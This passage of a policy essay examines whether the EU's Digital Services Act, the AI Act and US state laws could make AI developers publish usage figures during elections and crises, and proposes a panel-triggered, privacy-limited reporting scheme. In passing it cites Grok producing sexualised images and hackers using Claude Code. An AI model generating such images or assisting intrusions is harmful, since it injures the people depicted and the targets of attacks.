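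ChatGPT's DSA designation may not cover ordinary chats. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. In Stan's example, the DSA should now apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when they discuss whom to vote for.

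If a voter in Lyon asks ChatGPT where to vote and it looks up the answer, the Act probably covers that answer. The line is awkward because the Act may not cover answers from training data, which are more likely to be out of date. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this problem, since companies must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat function.

The risk assessments will come too late to help in a crisis. Companies publish them once a year along with outside audits, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call the reports "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". The Commission designated the first companies in April 2023, and they published their first reports in November 2024. At that pace, ChatGPT's first report would appear around March 2028.

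### Researcher access since 2025

*Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* explains that Article 40(12) gives researchers access to a service's public data, in real time if possible. This could help them study Grok's public replies on X, but it won't give them access to private ChatGPT conversations.

The Commission enforces this rule, but slowly. By October 2025 it had issued preliminary findings on researcher access against four platforms, according to EU Reporter (2025). In December 2025, two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. This was the first fine under the Act. Access still varies by company. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that platforms disagree even about which data are public, and that X has rejected about three-quarters of researchers'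 applications while TikTok has approved about three-quarters.

Article 40(4) covers internal data, so researchers could in principle use it to get counts of what people ask ChatGPT. They apply to a national regulator, and Ireland's media regulator makes the final decision for most of the large companies, including OpenAI. The process opened in October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that none had yet led to access. Regulators still had not approved any by mid-September, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

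Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their own application, which was one of the first. They wanted TikTok data to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a refusal on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later. The application failed five of seven criteria. For example, they hadn't proved that they worked at universities, because their documents weren't in an official language of the deciding authority. They accept much of the blame and think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data.

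France is due to hold the first round of its presidential election in April 2027. If a researcher applied for ChatGPT data on the first working day of that year, a reply that took 80 working days would arrive in late April, after the first round. Even if the reply granted access, OpenAI would still have to prepare the data. An election office or a newspaper couldn't apply, because the route is for non-commercial research.

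Article 40(4) is more promising for studies between crises. AlgorithmWatch used it to ask Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read Google's AI-written summary. If that request succeeds, it will set a precedent for requiring a company to measure how people use AI.

### Powers the EU already has for a crisis

EU legislators added Article 36 after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. When extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health in a large part of the EU, the Commission can order designated companies to assess whether people's use of their services is making the threat worse, to act on what they find, and to report back on set dates. A board of national regulators must first recommend the order, and it must vote within 48 hours of its chair's request. The order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up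 to three more.

This is the closest thing in current law to crisis reporting. To assess ChatGPT's part in a war, OpenAI would almost certainly have to count what people ask about the war. But the company would send its report to the Commission and would have no duty to publish the counts. An ordinary election also would not qualify as a crisis.

Article 48 covers voluntary crisis protocols, which companies draw up and test in advance with the Commission's help. A protocol must define the crisis, set each participant's role, state how the protocol starts and how long it lasts, protect fundamental rights, and require a public report afterwards. A developer could agree in such a protocol to publish daily usage figures. This seems the most practical way to begin in Europe because it needs no new law.

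Under the AI Act, harm triggers the duty to report. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include tools intended to influence voters but generally not all-purpose chatbots. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident means something like a death, a major failure of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, so a surge of questions about a closed polling station wouldn't count.

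### American law

The American state laws were written for catastrophes. SB 53 covers incidents such as stolen model weights that lead to injuries, or a loss of control over a model. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will test how companies handle severe risks, and nothing suggests they will cover what voters ask AI models.

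The June 2026 executive order concerns models before their release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). At that stage there is no public use to count.

SB 53 might still help indirectly, because it lets California penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. If a company wrote crisis reporting into its framework, California might be able to enforce that promise, although a court could decide that election figures are unrelated to the catastrophic risks the law covers.

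Congress could simply ask AI companies for usage figures, but two of its members recently wrote to seven technology companies without doing so. In their letter of 13 May, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked six questions about training data, audits, labels and the correction of errors about candidates, and requested replies within 30 days (Office of Representative Lawler, 2026). They mentioned that tens of millions of Americans use AI to research candidates and voting, but did not ask how many of them use each company's chatbot or what they want to know.

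### Who should start a crisis report

No one needs to declare a crisis for daily reports to start before an election. They could start four weeks before the vote, or on the day officials call the election if that is later. France's president called the 2024 election only 21 days before the first round, so under this rule the reports would have started on the day he called it. The reports should continue until officials certify the result, because rumours about the count start when voting ends.

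Wars and security incidents need someone to decide. The delays in the table are estimates.

| Who starts the report | Delay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | None | Nobody can block it | Useless for anything unscheduled |
| Independent panel | About a day | Neither the company nor the government controls it | Knows only what is public or what someone tells it |
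| Regulator | Two days or more | Can compel and fine | The government may be a party to the crisis |
| The company | Hours | Sees a surge first | May keep quiet when the figures are embarrassing |

Relying on the developer, a panel or a regulator to start a report would have failed in at least one recent case each. When Grok was producing sexualised images in January 2026, xAI had strong reasons not to start a report on itself, though a panel could have acted on what anyone could see on X. When hackers used Claude Code in September 2025, only Anthropic knew, so no panel or regulator could have started a report. During the American raid on Venezuela, a US regulator would have had to ask about its own government's operation.

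The best arrangement would therefore let either the company or the panel start a report. A company that detected a serious incident would have to tell the panel in confidence within a day, even if it thought a public report should wait. The regulator could ask the panel to vote and fine a company that ignored the result, but it couldn't start or stop a report by itself.

The panel might have five members, with three votes needed to start. A national statistics office, an association of election officials, an aid organisation, a press body and a university could each nominate one member for a fixed term, so that nobody could remove members during a crisis. A levy on large developers could pay for the panel, as long as the companies had no say in how it spent the money.

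#### What counts as evidence

The panel should act on public events from a list written in advance, such as an armed attack on a country, a state of emergency, or an emergency warning from a national cybersecurity agency. It shouldn't have to prove that people are asking chatbots about the event, because only the report could show that.

A surge of questions with no public event behind it needs more caution, because an attacker may have planted the questions. Before acting on it, the panel could require a similar rise at two developers, or at one developer and in an outside group of volunteers who share their chats.

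All this works only if the developer has been counting the fixed topics every week, so that a baseline exists on the first day of a war. To start a report, the company would then only have to change how often and in how much detail it publishes, which is much easier than building a system after the crisis begins.

#### Who gets the figures

Everyone should get the main table at the same time, while local details should go privately to election offices and vetted aid agencies. Police, intelligence services and armed forces should get only what the public gets. They have other legal ways to seek evidence about a suspect, which usually involve a judge.

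### When it should stop

A report on a war or an incident should expire after 30 days unless the panel votes to renew it. Starting a report should be easier than continuing it, because an unnecessary first week does little harm but privacy losses add up. The specimen report in the previous section used a total ε of 2 per person in 30 days. Twelve such periods would bring the total to 24, which would protect almost nobody's privacy.

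One solution is to halve ε at each renewal. The total then never exceeds 4, however long the war lasts, but the noise doubles each time. If the noise scale starts at 2.5, it reaches 80 in the sixth month. A national count of 4,000 would still be usable, since the error would usually be under 240, but a regional count of 50 would be worthless. The published figures would therefore lose local detail as a war went on, which is also safer for the people living through it.

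Sometimes a topic has to be removed from the report immediately, for instance because soldiers are using the figures to find a crossing. Any panel member or the company should be able to suspend a topic for 72 hours while the panel votes. The report would show "suspended" in that row. A government that wants a topic removed would have to ask the panel, which would record the request and publish it after the crisis.

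When the report ends, the company should delete its stored samples, its labels and its lists of who asked about what, all by a date it announced at the start. The panel could then publish a short review of who started the report, who asked for changes and whether anyone used the figures. If no official can name a decision that depended on the figures, the next report should be smaller.

### Objections to a legal duty

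#### Governments could use it for surveillance

The police could demand the topic labels behind the counts. They can often already demand the conversations, but the labels would help them find the relevant ones much faster.

The law can reduce this danger by requiring quick deletion and by forbidding agencies to ask for labels that exist only because of the report. Age checks are similar, since a company also learns something sensitive in order to comply with the DSA. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise platforms not to store a user's estimated age permanently just to meet the DSA's rules on protecting children, and the same principle would suit topic labels.

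It also matters who receives the data. Stein and colleagues cite Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. A statistics office has less use for a list of protesters than an interior ministry does, and it has a reputation for confidentiality to protect.

None of this would restrain an authoritarian government that copied the law and put protests at the top of the list of topics. A developer may be able to refuse, or to leave that country out of its reports, but it may also have staff there whom the police can arrest. This risk is the best argument against compulsory reporting. It supports keeping any legal duty narrow, perhaps limited to elections and questions about how to vote, and leaving wars to voluntary protocols.

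#### Politicians would decide what to count

A ruling party might want a daily count of questions about voter fraud but not of questions about closed polling places. Even well-meaning politicians have their own priorities. In their letter, Lawler and Gottheimer asked the companies to promise not to rank official campaign websites lower in political answers, which would mainly benefit candidates.

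Fixing the topics in public months before the vote makes this harder, as does limiting them to things every party's voters need, such as registration, deadlines and polling places. In the United States, the First Amendment is another reason to limit the topics this way. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring counts of "election disinformation" might well fail for the same reason, but one requiring counts of people asking where to vote has a better chance, because nobody has to take a side to produce them.

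#### The figures are trade secrets

A company can reasonably keep its total traffic, customers' names and methods for catching attackers secret. It can publish a traffic index and show the rest only to an auditor. European law already works roughly this way. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that OpenAI's duty to share data with vetted researchers includes safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. A company that objects to a request on those grounds must propose another way to provide suitable data.

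Social media companies' behaviour is a reason for some scepticism when companies cite privacy. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) found that these companies cited it when they restricted researchers' access, while giving commercial partners extensive access. X, for example, charged researchers $5,000 a month for two million posts and sold partners a full stream for about $42,000. AI developers aren't known to sell conversations this way. But OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, and if it ever tells advertisers how many people ask about a product, it will struggle to justify withholding similar counts for election topics such as mail ballots.

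#### Small developers couldn't afford it

Small companies shouldn't have to publish these reports, and the DSA's threshold of 45 million users and New York's threshold of $500 million in revenue both exempt them. For a company just above New York's threshold, computing for a 30-day report would cost $60,000 at the earlier estimate of $2,000 a day, or about 0.01% of its revenue. Staff would cost more, but not enough to threaten the business.

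Size is an imperfect test, though, because a small chatbot in Amharic could matter more in an Ethiopian election than Claude. The panel could give companies that run small chatbots the labelling questions and software for free, and accept weekly figures from them.

#### People would move to models nobody monitors

Publishing a total count of misuse gives attackers little reason to switch to open-weight models they run themselves. They already have a much stronger reason, because the large developers scan for abuse and ban accounts. A falling count may therefore mean only that attackers have switched.

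Ordinary users are the more serious concern, because some may stop asking about subjects such as abortion. Limiting the reports to voting would avoid most of this. The developer could also introduce daily reports in some countries a few months before others and compare how often people ask about sensitive subjects. Outside panels could check whether those who stopped had switched to another chatbot. If many people had stopped asking about their health because of a report on elections, the report would be doing more harm than good, and the developer should change or end it.
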